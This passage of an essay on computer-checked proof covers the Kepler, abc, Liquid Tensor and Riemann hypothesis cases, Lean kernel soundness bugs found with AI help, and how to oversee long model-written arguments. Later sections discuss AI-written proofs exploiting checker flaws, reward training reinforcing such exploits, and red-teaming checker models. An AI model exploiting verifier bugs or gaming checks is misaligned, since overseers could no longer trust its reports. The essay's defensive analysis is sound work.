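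The inequalities also came from many separate sessions, but a program combined those results. For each theorem, a modified version of HOL Light wrote out the statement with every definition it depends on, back to the basic ones in the kernel, and computed a short fingerprint of the text. The final session accepted a theorem only if its own computation gave the same fingerprint, so nobody had to compare definitions by eye.

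Proofs still don't move easily between systems. In October 2026, *The Borowiecki-Broere Generalized Total Coloring Conjecture for Planar Graphs* presented a Lean proof that takes the four colour theorem as one of its six axioms, 21 years after Gonthier proved it in Coq.

### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because its proof survives a social process, not because of chains of formal logic. The proof's author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Formal proofs about programs are too long and tedious for anyone to read, so they can't go through this process, and people must believe them blindly or not at all. The three concluded that program verification was "bound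 to fail".

Kempe's proof is one of the examples they use to argue that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. Heawood did correct this one, but it took eleven years, even though the paper was readable and the problem was famous. Such corrections depend on somebody rereading an argument that everyone already accepts.

Appel and Haken's proof fits the social account better. It passed refereeing, but doubts persisted until Robertson and colleagues simplified the argument. Yet their version relied more heavily on computers, which they considered more reliable than people for long checks.

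The Kepler conjecture is the hardest case for De Millo and colleagues' argument. Twelve experts spent years on the proof and couldn't certify it. The formal proof settled the matter, though few people will read its 500,000 lines. De Millo and colleagues were right that readers can't absorb such a proof, but wrong that this prevents people from reasonably believing it.

Social processes still matter in deciding which checker to trust. Gonthier argues that Coq deserves confidence because people test it on many unrelated jobs. Three groups ran all of Flyspeck's checks, and Mark Adams replayed the main part in another proof assistant, HOL Zero. It is much easier to build trust in one small program that many people use than in each long proof separately.

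De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs have complicated specifications that keep changing. The two theorems don't answer this objection, because both have short statements everybody agrees on. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reports that a colleague of the editor who was reprinting their paper accused it of polemical overreach. The charge is fair for theorems and small programs, but less so for something like a payroll system, whose specification may be too long for anyone to review.

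### Long arguments from a model

A model can write a 300-page argument far faster than a person can read it, so overseers will often be in the position of Hales's referees. Spot checks can easily miss a rare error. If an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them wrong, and an overseer checks 500 at random, the chance of finding the error is 5 per cent.

For repetitive work, such as confirming that 40,000 expense claims follow a company's rules, the model can do as Gonthier did and write a short program that tests a claim, then explain why the program matches the rules. The overseer reads the program and the explanation instead of a paragraph on each claim, and then runs the program.

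Kempe's error suggests a different precaution. When an argument combines two operations that are each valid alone, the overseer can ask the model to carry out both on examples where the operations might interfere, which Kempe's paper did not do.

If several models divide a task, one model's conclusion often becomes another's assumption. Paraphrasing the conclusion at that point carries the same risk as Flyspeck's hand translation. It is safer to write the shared claim and its definitions in one file and have a program confirm that both models used exactly that text.

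## The abc conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment, two proofs with one doubted step

The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof understood it but couldn't finish checking it. Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and experts still disagree about what its decisive step means. Peter Scholze, the best-known critic of that proof, also doubted one of his own. In December 2020 he publicly asked others to check it by computer, and within six months a group using Lean had settled his doubt.

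### Sums with few prime factors

The abc conjecture is about equations a + b = c in which a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d = 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the larger numbers are powers of small primes (5³ and 2⁷), so d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

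Infinitely many triples have c > d. For example, 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives one for every positive integer n. Since 8 divides 9ⁿ − 1, the product of its distinct prime factors is at most a quarter of it. The only other prime is 3, from 9ⁿ, so d is less than three quarters of c.

According to the conjecture, c rarely exceeds d by much more than this. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states it as follows: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε). If ε = 0.4, then 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these triples, because 30^1.4 is about 117. If ε = 0.5, it isn't, because 30^1.5 is about 164.

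A proof of the abc conjecture would have many consequences, including most of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Then d, the product of the distinct primes dividing xyz, is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so c = zⁿ is greater than d^(4/3). The conjecture allows only finitely many such triples, so the equation could have only finitely many such solutions.

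### Seven hundred pages in a new vocabulary

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), set out his proof in four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). They take up about 720 journal pages, use many terms he invented and rely on his long series of earlier papers. Project LANA (2026), a group trying to formalise the theory in Lean, recalls that many outside experts couldn't tell which points they needed to check. Three months after the release, O'Neil argued that anyone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves.

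The overall plan is easier to describe. Each abc triple gives rise to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, and a number h measures the curve's size. Suppose one can show that

N·h ≤ h + C

for some N of at least 2 and some fairly small C. Then h ≤ C/(N − 1), so h can't be very large, and bounds of this kind lead to the abc conjecture.

To get such an inequality, Mochizuki connects two copies of a number system by a map that resembles raising to the N-th power. Powers preserve multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (1 + 1)² = 4 while 1² + 1² = 2. The two copies therefore share only part of their structure. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes an algorithm that uses the shared part to reconstruct certain sizes. The algorithm loses some information, so it returns a range of possible answers. The inequality follows if the size of the original object lies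 in that range, as Corollary 3.12 requires.

### The objection and the reply

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then published a manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, which argues that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 fails and that small changes won't repair it.

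They reduced the step to a diagram of six copies of the real number line, with a rule for translating numbers from one copy to the next. Two routes through the diagram should give the same result, but one leaves numbers unchanged and the other multiplies them by the average of the squares from 1² to m², where m depends on a prime number chosen at the start. For the prime 11, m is 5 and the average is 11. Suppose the inequality was meant to be 11h ≤ h + C. Allowing for a mismatch of this size turns it into something like 11h ≤ 11h + C, which is true for every h and so puts no limit on h.

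Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory has to keep apart. He agrees that the mismatch appears within a single number system, and says this is why he uses separately labelled copies. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls his critics the "redundant copies school".

The critics have a good answer to this. The corollary compares two sizes, so someone must eventually state how a number from one calculation corresponds to a number from the other, whatever their labels. In the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, similarly compares the labels to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither reports the error. Another commenter quotes Scholze as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that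 anything like what Mochizuki does can work".

Mochizuki's best defence is that the diagram doesn't represent his argument. Project LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that the two routes give different results and that correcting for the difference would make the inequality useless. But on its reading, Mochizuki compares two sizes within the same copy of the number system, so the mismatch doesn't by itself refute him. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist in the group, had already concluded that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication. This defence answers the charge that the strategy can't work, but it doesn't explain why the original size lies in the algorithm's range.

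The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but this changed few minds. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory.

Kirti Joshi takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He argues that Mochizuki's proof needs many different versions of the same arithmetic but never shows how to exhibit them, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that such versions can't exist. He says his own work constructs them and completes the proof. Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, reports that both Mochizuki and Scholze reject this, and that the experts he asked were pessimistic about it.

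### Project LANA reaches a wall

Preparations for Project LANA began in 2023, and the project stayed secret until March 2026. Fumiharu Kato leads it, and the other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Kawakami supports it financially. Hoshi's job was to explain the theory to the others, but after more than a year of intensive meetings many of them still felt they couldn't derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, an obstacle they called "the wall".

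At a meeting in San Diego in February 2026 they located it precisely enough to express as an equation. There are two ways to match one copy of the real line with another. One, η_q, comes directly from the original object. The other, η_S, comes from the algorithm and depends on a choice S. The group needs to show that

η_q = η_S for at least one permitted choice of S.

It believes that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture would follow. It has no proof of the equation, but doesn't consider it obviously false.

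Part of the difficulty is that two things can be "the same" in different senses. Mochizuki writes that the algorithm's output is linked to its input by isomorphisms, which are matchings that preserve structure. Project LANA points out that any two objects of the relevant kind are isomorphic, so the claim is empty if "linked" means only that an isomorphism exists. For example, a scale in miles can be matched to a scale in kilometres in many ways. Matching 1 mile to 1 kilometre and matching it to 1.61 kilometres both preserve order and addition, but only the second preserves distance, so knowing that the scales match isn't enough to convert a measurement.

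Topaz then wrote a Lean outline of the argument up to the wall, and Mochizuki's group wrote code intended to fill the gap. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) says this code records the logic of the final part of the theory "in a nonnegatable fashion". He also calls it skeletal and not yet suitable for public release, and places the work early in the first of five stages. Project LANA says the wall remains and the code still contains many black boxes, parts whose contents nobody has filled in.

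Lean can accept such code without settling the dispute. If a file assumes that η_q = η_S for some S, the kernel can correctly confirm that the corollary follows, just as HOL Light confirmed that the Kepler conjecture followed from an imported assumption about graphs. The value of the check then depends on what the black boxes assume, and outsiders can't inspect Mochizuki's code to find out.

On 17 July 2026 the group presented an interim report and said it was still suspending judgement. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) leaves open whether the group has found a real gap or doesn't yet understand the theory well enough. Many members, but not all, think the original paper contains no formalisable proof. The group plans to keep discussing the disputed point with Mochizuki and to refine it until they can express it fully in Lean.

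Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that the journal published a proof with a gap at the step Scholze and Stix had identified. A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, objects that Project LANA describes a different problem at that step. Woit has a case because, eight years after the Kyoto meeting, the project's sympathetic team, which included an expert from Mochizuki's institute, couldn't find the missing justification. This strongly suggests that the papers don't contain it. Keller also has a case, because the team's equation is not the diagram that Scholze and Stix refuted. The team's report therefore doesn't confirm Scholze and Stix's further claim that small changes can't rescue the proof.

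Formalisation could end the dispute in Mochizuki's favour more easily than against him. The mathematician Timothy Chow explains in the comments on Woit's earlier post that a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle it. If nobody produces one, Mochizuki can always say that the people trying didn't understand his theory. A formal proof could refute the conjecture if it were false, but it can't show that a particular text lacks the ideas for a proof.

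### Scholze's own doubt

Scholze's doubt concerned a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in 2019. They were rebuilding the foundations of part of analysis so that methods from algebra would work there, and much of the new theory rested on one result about what they call liquid vector spaces. It states that

Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1,

where 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, S is a profinite set and V is a p-Banach space. Roughly, the groups on the left measure ways in which algebraic constructions can fail, and the theory needs them all to be zero. Few people know all these terms, but each has a definition that specialists agree on.

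In his challenge on the Xena Project blog, Scholze wrote that he had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and still had small doubts. Study groups around the world had read the lecture notes, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof. He also worried that other mathematicians would use the theorem without rereading the argument, so a mistake might stay hidden. He asked for a formal proof, and Commelin and Topaz led the effort, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

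### Dividing the work with a blueprint

The team worked from a blueprint, a web document that divides a proof into small numbered entries. Each entry gives an exact statement, an ordinary proof and a list of the earlier entries it uses. Patrick Massot's software links the entries to the Lean code and draws a graph whose colours show which statements have formal proofs.

Lean lets people use a statement before anyone has proved it. A user writes "sorry" where the proof should be, and Lean marks everything that depends on the statement as unfinished. So one person can prove a lemma while another uses it elsewhere, as long as neither changes the statement.

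Contributors didn't need to understand the whole theory. One of the lemmas was Gordan's lemma, a 19th-century result about points with whole-number coordinates, which somebody can prove in Lean without having heard of liquid vector spaces. In a simple case, every such point (x, y) with y between 0 and 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The point (3, 4) is (1, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 2). The general lemma says that finitely many points always suffice for regions bounded in this way by lines or planes with rational slopes.

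The team first formalized a technical theorem that contained the part Scholze doubted, finishing at the end of May 2021. A week later, he announced that Lean had verified everything he had been unsure about. The rest of the argument used more standard mathematics, but much of that wasn't yet in Lean's library, so the full theorem took until July 2022.

The original proof turned out to be correct apart from minor imprecisions, and the team learnt more about why it works. The proof moves from the real numbers to series with whole-number coefficients, and Scholze hadn't understood why this was necessary. He found the answer in the geometry needed for Gordan's lemma. When p is less than 1, the basic shapes in the theory aren't convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a shape can leave it. For p = ½, one such shape in the plane contains the points where √|x| + √|y| is at most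 1. It includes (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. Scholze realised that moving to whole-number coefficients replaces a problem about non-convex shapes with an easier, convex problem about whole numbers.

Commelin also found that an explicit and much simpler construction could replace one of the proof's most advanced ingredients. Scholze could not keep all the proof's objects in his head at once, so he valued Lean's constant display of the current goal and assumptions, a kind of help that a weaker checker needs even more.

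### Why one doubt was easier to settle

Scholze's theorem had an agreed statement, and Scholze was willing to answer questions. When people asked Commelin afterwards whether Lean should be used to check IUT, he said only if experts from the Japanese community took part. Lean can check an argument once somebody has written it precisely, but it can't determine what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean.

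The comparison isn't entirely fair to Mochizuki. Clausen and Scholze's proof was correct, and a correct proof is easier to divide into true lemmas. If no valid argument exists for the step to Corollary 3.12, changing the proof's format would not have supplied one. A blueprint could still have shortened the dispute, because the entry for that step would have needed an exact statement and a list of premises. Project LANA wrote something close to that entry only in 2026.

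The same format would help with a model's argument. Suppose a model estimates how many homes in a city are empty. The census counts 41,000 households and the tax register lists 43,500 dwellings, so the model answers 2,500. If it writes only that the two sources correspond, an overseer who has doubts will struggle to say what is wrong. The model should state the step separately: "Each census household occupies exactly one registered dwelling, and no two households share a dwelling." It should also give how each source defines its terms and identify where the argument uses this claim.

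A housing official could then reply that the register counts a student hall with 300 households as one dwelling. That refutes the step, and the official doesn't need to read anything else. If the hall is the only exception, households occupy 40,701 dwellings and 2,799 are empty. If the official and the model still disagreed, they could send the same short step to someone else.

If an overseer asks for such a statement several times and gets only new wordings of "the sources correspond", the overseer should treat the conclusion as unsupported. The model is responsible for supplying a good argument, so the overseer doesn't need to prove that none exists, which, as Chow points out, may be impossible.

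## The Lean checker in 2026, when AI searched it for errors

Scholze's colleagues used Lean to look for an honest mistake. By 2026 AI models were writing large numbers of Lean proofs, and some of those models were also good at finding software flaws. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore treats any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, meaning it might exploit errors in Lean or mislead its reader.

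In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes two opposing reactions. Some readers assume that every paper with Lean code is correct. Others answer that Lean has had soundness errors and that models exploit flaws, so the check is weak evidence. The post argues that Lean code is real evidence once somebody has run certain tests on it, but notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

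### From the editor to an outside checker

Lean users write theorems and proofs in a fairly readable language. The elaborator, a front end that nobody has to trust, fills in the details, runs the tactics and users' own programs, and produces a proof term for the kernel.

Lean can also export the term to a file for other programs to check. Chris Bailey announced one such program, now called nanoda, in a January 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive. He wrote it in Rust, while Lean's own kernel is in C++. Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself, which lets him prove theorems about it.

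The manual describes four checks, each of which guards against more than the one before.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Finds gaps and errors in the theorem's own proof |
| List of the axioms used | Finds gaps in earlier results that the theorem relies on, and any axioms the author added |
| Kernel run on the stored proofs | Finds theorems that a program recorded without proof |
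| Comparator with an outside checker | Protects against malicious code, and against errors that only some of the checkers have |

The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that after the last check, users still trust Lean's logic, Comparator, the sandbox where it builds the proof, and their own reading of the statement. They also trust that no proof exploits errors in all the checkers at once.

In a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Carneiro distinguished the claim that Lean's kernel accepts only theorems of Lean's logic from the claim that this logic is free of contradictions. He worried more about the kernel, because "in a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors". The errors people found in 2026 were of this kind.

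### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

People working with Claude had already found seven soundness errors in Rocq before the summer of 2026, any of which could let it accept a false theorem. Rocq had a history of such errors, and Carneiro writes that this was part of why Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The code contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

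Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to an error in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False, which should have no proof. A checker that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of any statement X, because "if False, then X" is valid and modus ponens then gives X. The same error could therefore also have been used to "prove" the Collatz conjecture.

The kernel omitted a type check when handling nested inductive types, which are data types that contain collections of themselves, as a folder can contain a list of folders. Nanoda made this check but lacked an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both gaps.

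De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. They released it the same day, and the release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), warns that the error could defeat Comparator too. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's gap, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel error, so Kumar's proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report.

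The elaborator would have rejected the faulty definition, but Lean lets users write programs that send definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting these programs. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. He is right, because if the kernel were safe only when the elaborator worked correctly, users would have to trust the elaborator too.

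Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found more programming mistakes, which Lean's developers fixed in six changes. They also added the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena's tests. The search continued in August, and de Moura published a second report about it on 24 August. Openwall (2026), a page on a computer security site, quotes his prediction that "this is going to keep happening".

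### Paulson's reading and de Moura's

Paulson wrote about this episode in a 30 July post, which is also the source of his comparison of stored proofs to a spare car. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much, since it handles nested types itself, and he sees little value in a second checker that failed together with the first. For people whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own correctness proof.

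De Moura emphasises that Lean's logic was sound and only the program was wrong. He thinks the episode supports independent checking, because getting a false theorem accepted took separate errors in two programs. Nanoda also caught every mistake that Selsam found.

That result weakens Paulson's case. Before it came out, he wrote that he knew of no kernel error that an independent checker had caught. Nanoda has now rejected proofs that exploit several kernel errors, although people made those proofs to test the kernel and nobody was relying on them.

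Paulson's diagnosis of the cause holds up better. The error was in code that his preferred systems don't have in their kernels, and Lean's developers have since moved toward his approach. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, announced a tool in August that constructs every kind of inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. This is very close to what Paulson calls honest toil. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the doubts about the theory of nested types, but he agrees that the code for them involves messy bookkeeping, where mistakes are more likely.

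### When a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each miss a flawed proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. In general, the chance that both miss it is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second does *given that the first has*. If the second shares a tenth of the first one's errors, both miss the flaw with probability at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their errors were unrelated. If the second is an exact copy of the first, the probability is 1 in 1,000, the same as for one checker.

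Carneiro had ported lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so lean4lean had the same error. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". But Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof for inductive types would have exposed the error. An earlier stage of the same work had already exposed another soundness error in the kernel.

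Separate authors and programming languages don't guarantee unrelated errors either. In February 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena had five separate checkers, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. By late November it had 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The Arena runs them on 97 invalid proofs. Six entries, written in five programming languages, accept the same invalid proof, which involves nested types, as the Collatz exploit did.

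Each of the six checkers accepts between two and six of the 97 invalid proofs. If each checker's mistakes were random, the chance that all six would accept the same invalid proof would be about 1 in 6 million. Some of the checkers are related, since their names differ only by a suffix, but the six come from at least four projects. The most likely explanation is that some of Lean's rules are hard to implement, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. The leading checkers, including the official kernel and nanoda, accept none of the 97.

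The multiplication also assumes that flaws turn up by chance. An attacker can look for an error in each checker and combine the errors in one proof, as Kumar's proof did. If a model needs 100 hours to find an error in either checker, finding one in each might take 200 hours, and certainly not 10,000. The attacker then has to use both errors before anyone fixes either, so running the current version of each checker is an important part of the defence.

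### Con-leche, a checker with a consistency proof

Carneiro lists three ways to protect a proof assistant from errors: testing it, writing a second implementation and proving the program correct. Only a proof covers every input, including those an attacker designs. But Carneiro's project to produce such a proof had been running for years, and Breitner wanted something sooner.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that on 30 July he asked Claude to build a version of the checker nanoda that would justify its own work. It would contain a small LCF-style system for set theory, and whenever it inferred an expression's type, it would also prove the corresponding fact about sets. Users would then have to trust only the small system. After a few weeks the program could handle a good part of Lean's library Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

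Its successor, con-leche, needs no extra proof for each file, because a single theorem covers every file it could accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof of the theorem under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the theorem establishes that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each expression so that all the rules hold. In simplified form:

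- The type "natural number" becomes the set {0, 1, 2, …}, and the expression 3 becomes one of its members.
- A true statement, such as 2 + 2 = 4, becomes a set with exactly one member.
- A false statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, becomes the empty set.
- If an expression has a certain type, its set must be a member of the type's set. Since a statement is the type of its proofs, a proof must be a member of the statement's set.

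Suppose con-leche accepted a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. By the theorem, there would be a model in which that proof is a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can't accept such a proof. The same argument applies to False, and it holds no matter how cleverly someone constructed the file.

### What the proof of con-leche relies on

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. It has to assume something like this, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026), Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes that can't be reached from smaller ones by the usual operations. The paper also proves that this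 set theory and Lean's logic have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. Anyone who trusts the set theory on such questions can therefore trust Lean's logic on them too.

Con-leche is meant to guard against errors in the official Lean kernel, but that same kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a kernel error could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers can also test the proof, because it is an ordinary Lean export. The Lean Kernel Arena uses a 669-megabyte file from con-leche as a test, and nanoda accepts it. Con-leche accepts it too, but that adds little evidence, because a faulty checker might approve a faulty proof of its own correctness.

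The proof is about con-leche's Lean code, so, as with lean-zip, it doesn't cover Lean's compiler or runtime. An error in either could make the program behave differently from the code in the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an error of this general kind. The company found a flaw in a basic function for cutting up text while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The editor showed the blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof, even though the kernel's rules were sound.

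To guard against such errors, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so if a fault in Lean's runtime made con-leche accept a false theorem, con-ron would very probably reject it. By design, con-ron is independent of con-leche only in its compiler and runtime. Both programs use the same algorithm and rely on the same consistency theorem, so a mistake in that theorem's assumptions would affect both.

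### Speed and limits

Con-leche turned out to be faster than the kernel it checks. In October de Moura reported that it needed 0.69 times as many processor instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and finished in about 100 seconds with eight threads. By late November it needed about half as many. The Lean Kernel Arena converts instruction counts into processor time at a fixed rate:

| Checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | Memory |
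|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 min | 4.2 GB |

The theorem about con-leche establishes soundness but not completeness, so con-leche may fail to accept valid proofs. It gives no verdict on six of the Arena's 150 valid proofs and three of the 97 invalid ones. Lean4lean also rejects seven of the valid proofs. Failing to accept a valid proof inconveniences the person who wrote it but doesn't admit a false theorem.

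Lean 4.35.0 includes nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, along with a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option "--paranoid", the command runs all four as well as the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory, where an ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

The size of new proofs is the next difficulty. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to outside checkers won't scale to projects this large. His team plans a more compact file format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

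### Whether agents exploit the kernel unasked

People started all these searches, either to find errors or while reviewing code. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean error without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

His observation is reassuring, since he follows Lean's errors closely and many agents write Lean proofs every day. But it can't rule out unnoticed exploits, because a successful one would look like a finished proof. It is also weak evidence about training in which a model makes millions of attempts and gets a reward whenever Lean accepts one, since training would reinforce the use of any kernel error the model found by accident. Developers who train models this way have good reason to check accepted proofs with a second program, even if no agent has ever tried to cheat.

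### Several models as checkers

Overseers often ask a second model to confirm what a first one approved. If both come from the same company, or learned from much of the same text, the second may be more like lean4lean than nanoda. An overseer can measure this as the Arena does, by giving both models the same flawed arguments and comparing which ones they accept.

Suppose a law firm has two models check the case summaries that a third model writes. The firm plants one error in each of 1,000 summaries, and each checker misses 50 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only two or three of the same errors. If they both miss the same 40, the second checker catches only 10 of the 50 errors that got past the first, and the firm should look for a different kind of checker. A short program that looks up every quotation in the original judgment would miss many errors the models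 catch, but probably not the same ones they miss.

Some of the planted errors should come from a model whose task is to get past both checkers, because errors that people invent may be easier to catch. When a flawed summary gets through, the firm can add it to the test set, as Lean's developers did with Kumar's proof, and rerun the set each time it changes a checker.

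## The Riemann hypothesis proof, 17 million lines checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the primes follow their expected distribution about as closely as possible. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code has 17,374,215 lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code.

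The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. This joint statement answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog Xena eight days before the release:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
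4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit an error in Lean?

Programs can answer the last three questions. The Lean Language Reference points out that Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one, so people have to answer the first.

### Reading the statement

For a real number s greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where x is the real part and i² = −1. The extended function has a value everywhere except at s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

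Mathlib already contained a formal version, called RiemannHypothesis, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints in full. It takes two lines. The first gives the statement its name, without proving it. The second is the statement itself, which has five parts:

| Part | Meaning | What a mistake here would do |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, | With real numbers instead, the statement would be easy to prove, because −2, −4, −6 and so on are the only real zeros |
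| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, | Without this, the statement would say that almost all numbers have real part ½ |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 or so on (in Lean, n starts at 0), | Without this, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1, | Without this, the statement would depend on a meaningless value |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. | With whole-number division, Lean would round 1 / 2 down to 0 |

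The only difficult term is riemannZeta. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, construct it in three steps:

1. An integral defines a function Λ₀(s) for every complex number s.
2. Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. ζ(s) = π^(s/2) Λ(s) / Γ(s/2), where Γ is the gamma function, with a correction at s = 0.

Few people could tell at a glance that this is the zeta function, but Loeffler and Stoll also proved that riemannZeta satisfies a formula of Euler's, which fixes its value wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Complex analysis allows only one smooth extension from there to the rest of the plane, so riemannZeta must be the right function everywhere except possibly at 1.

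The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires one and sets 1/0 to 0 by convention, so Step 2 produces a meaningless number there. The formal hypothesis Loeffler first announced lacked the condition s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that nobody knew what this number was. If it had been zero, the statement would have been false, since the real part of 1 isn't ½, and a model could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Luckily, the number is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is about 0.577. Loeffler and Stoll warn that AI systems searching for proofs might exploit oversights like this one.

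### Statements that nobody has finished reading

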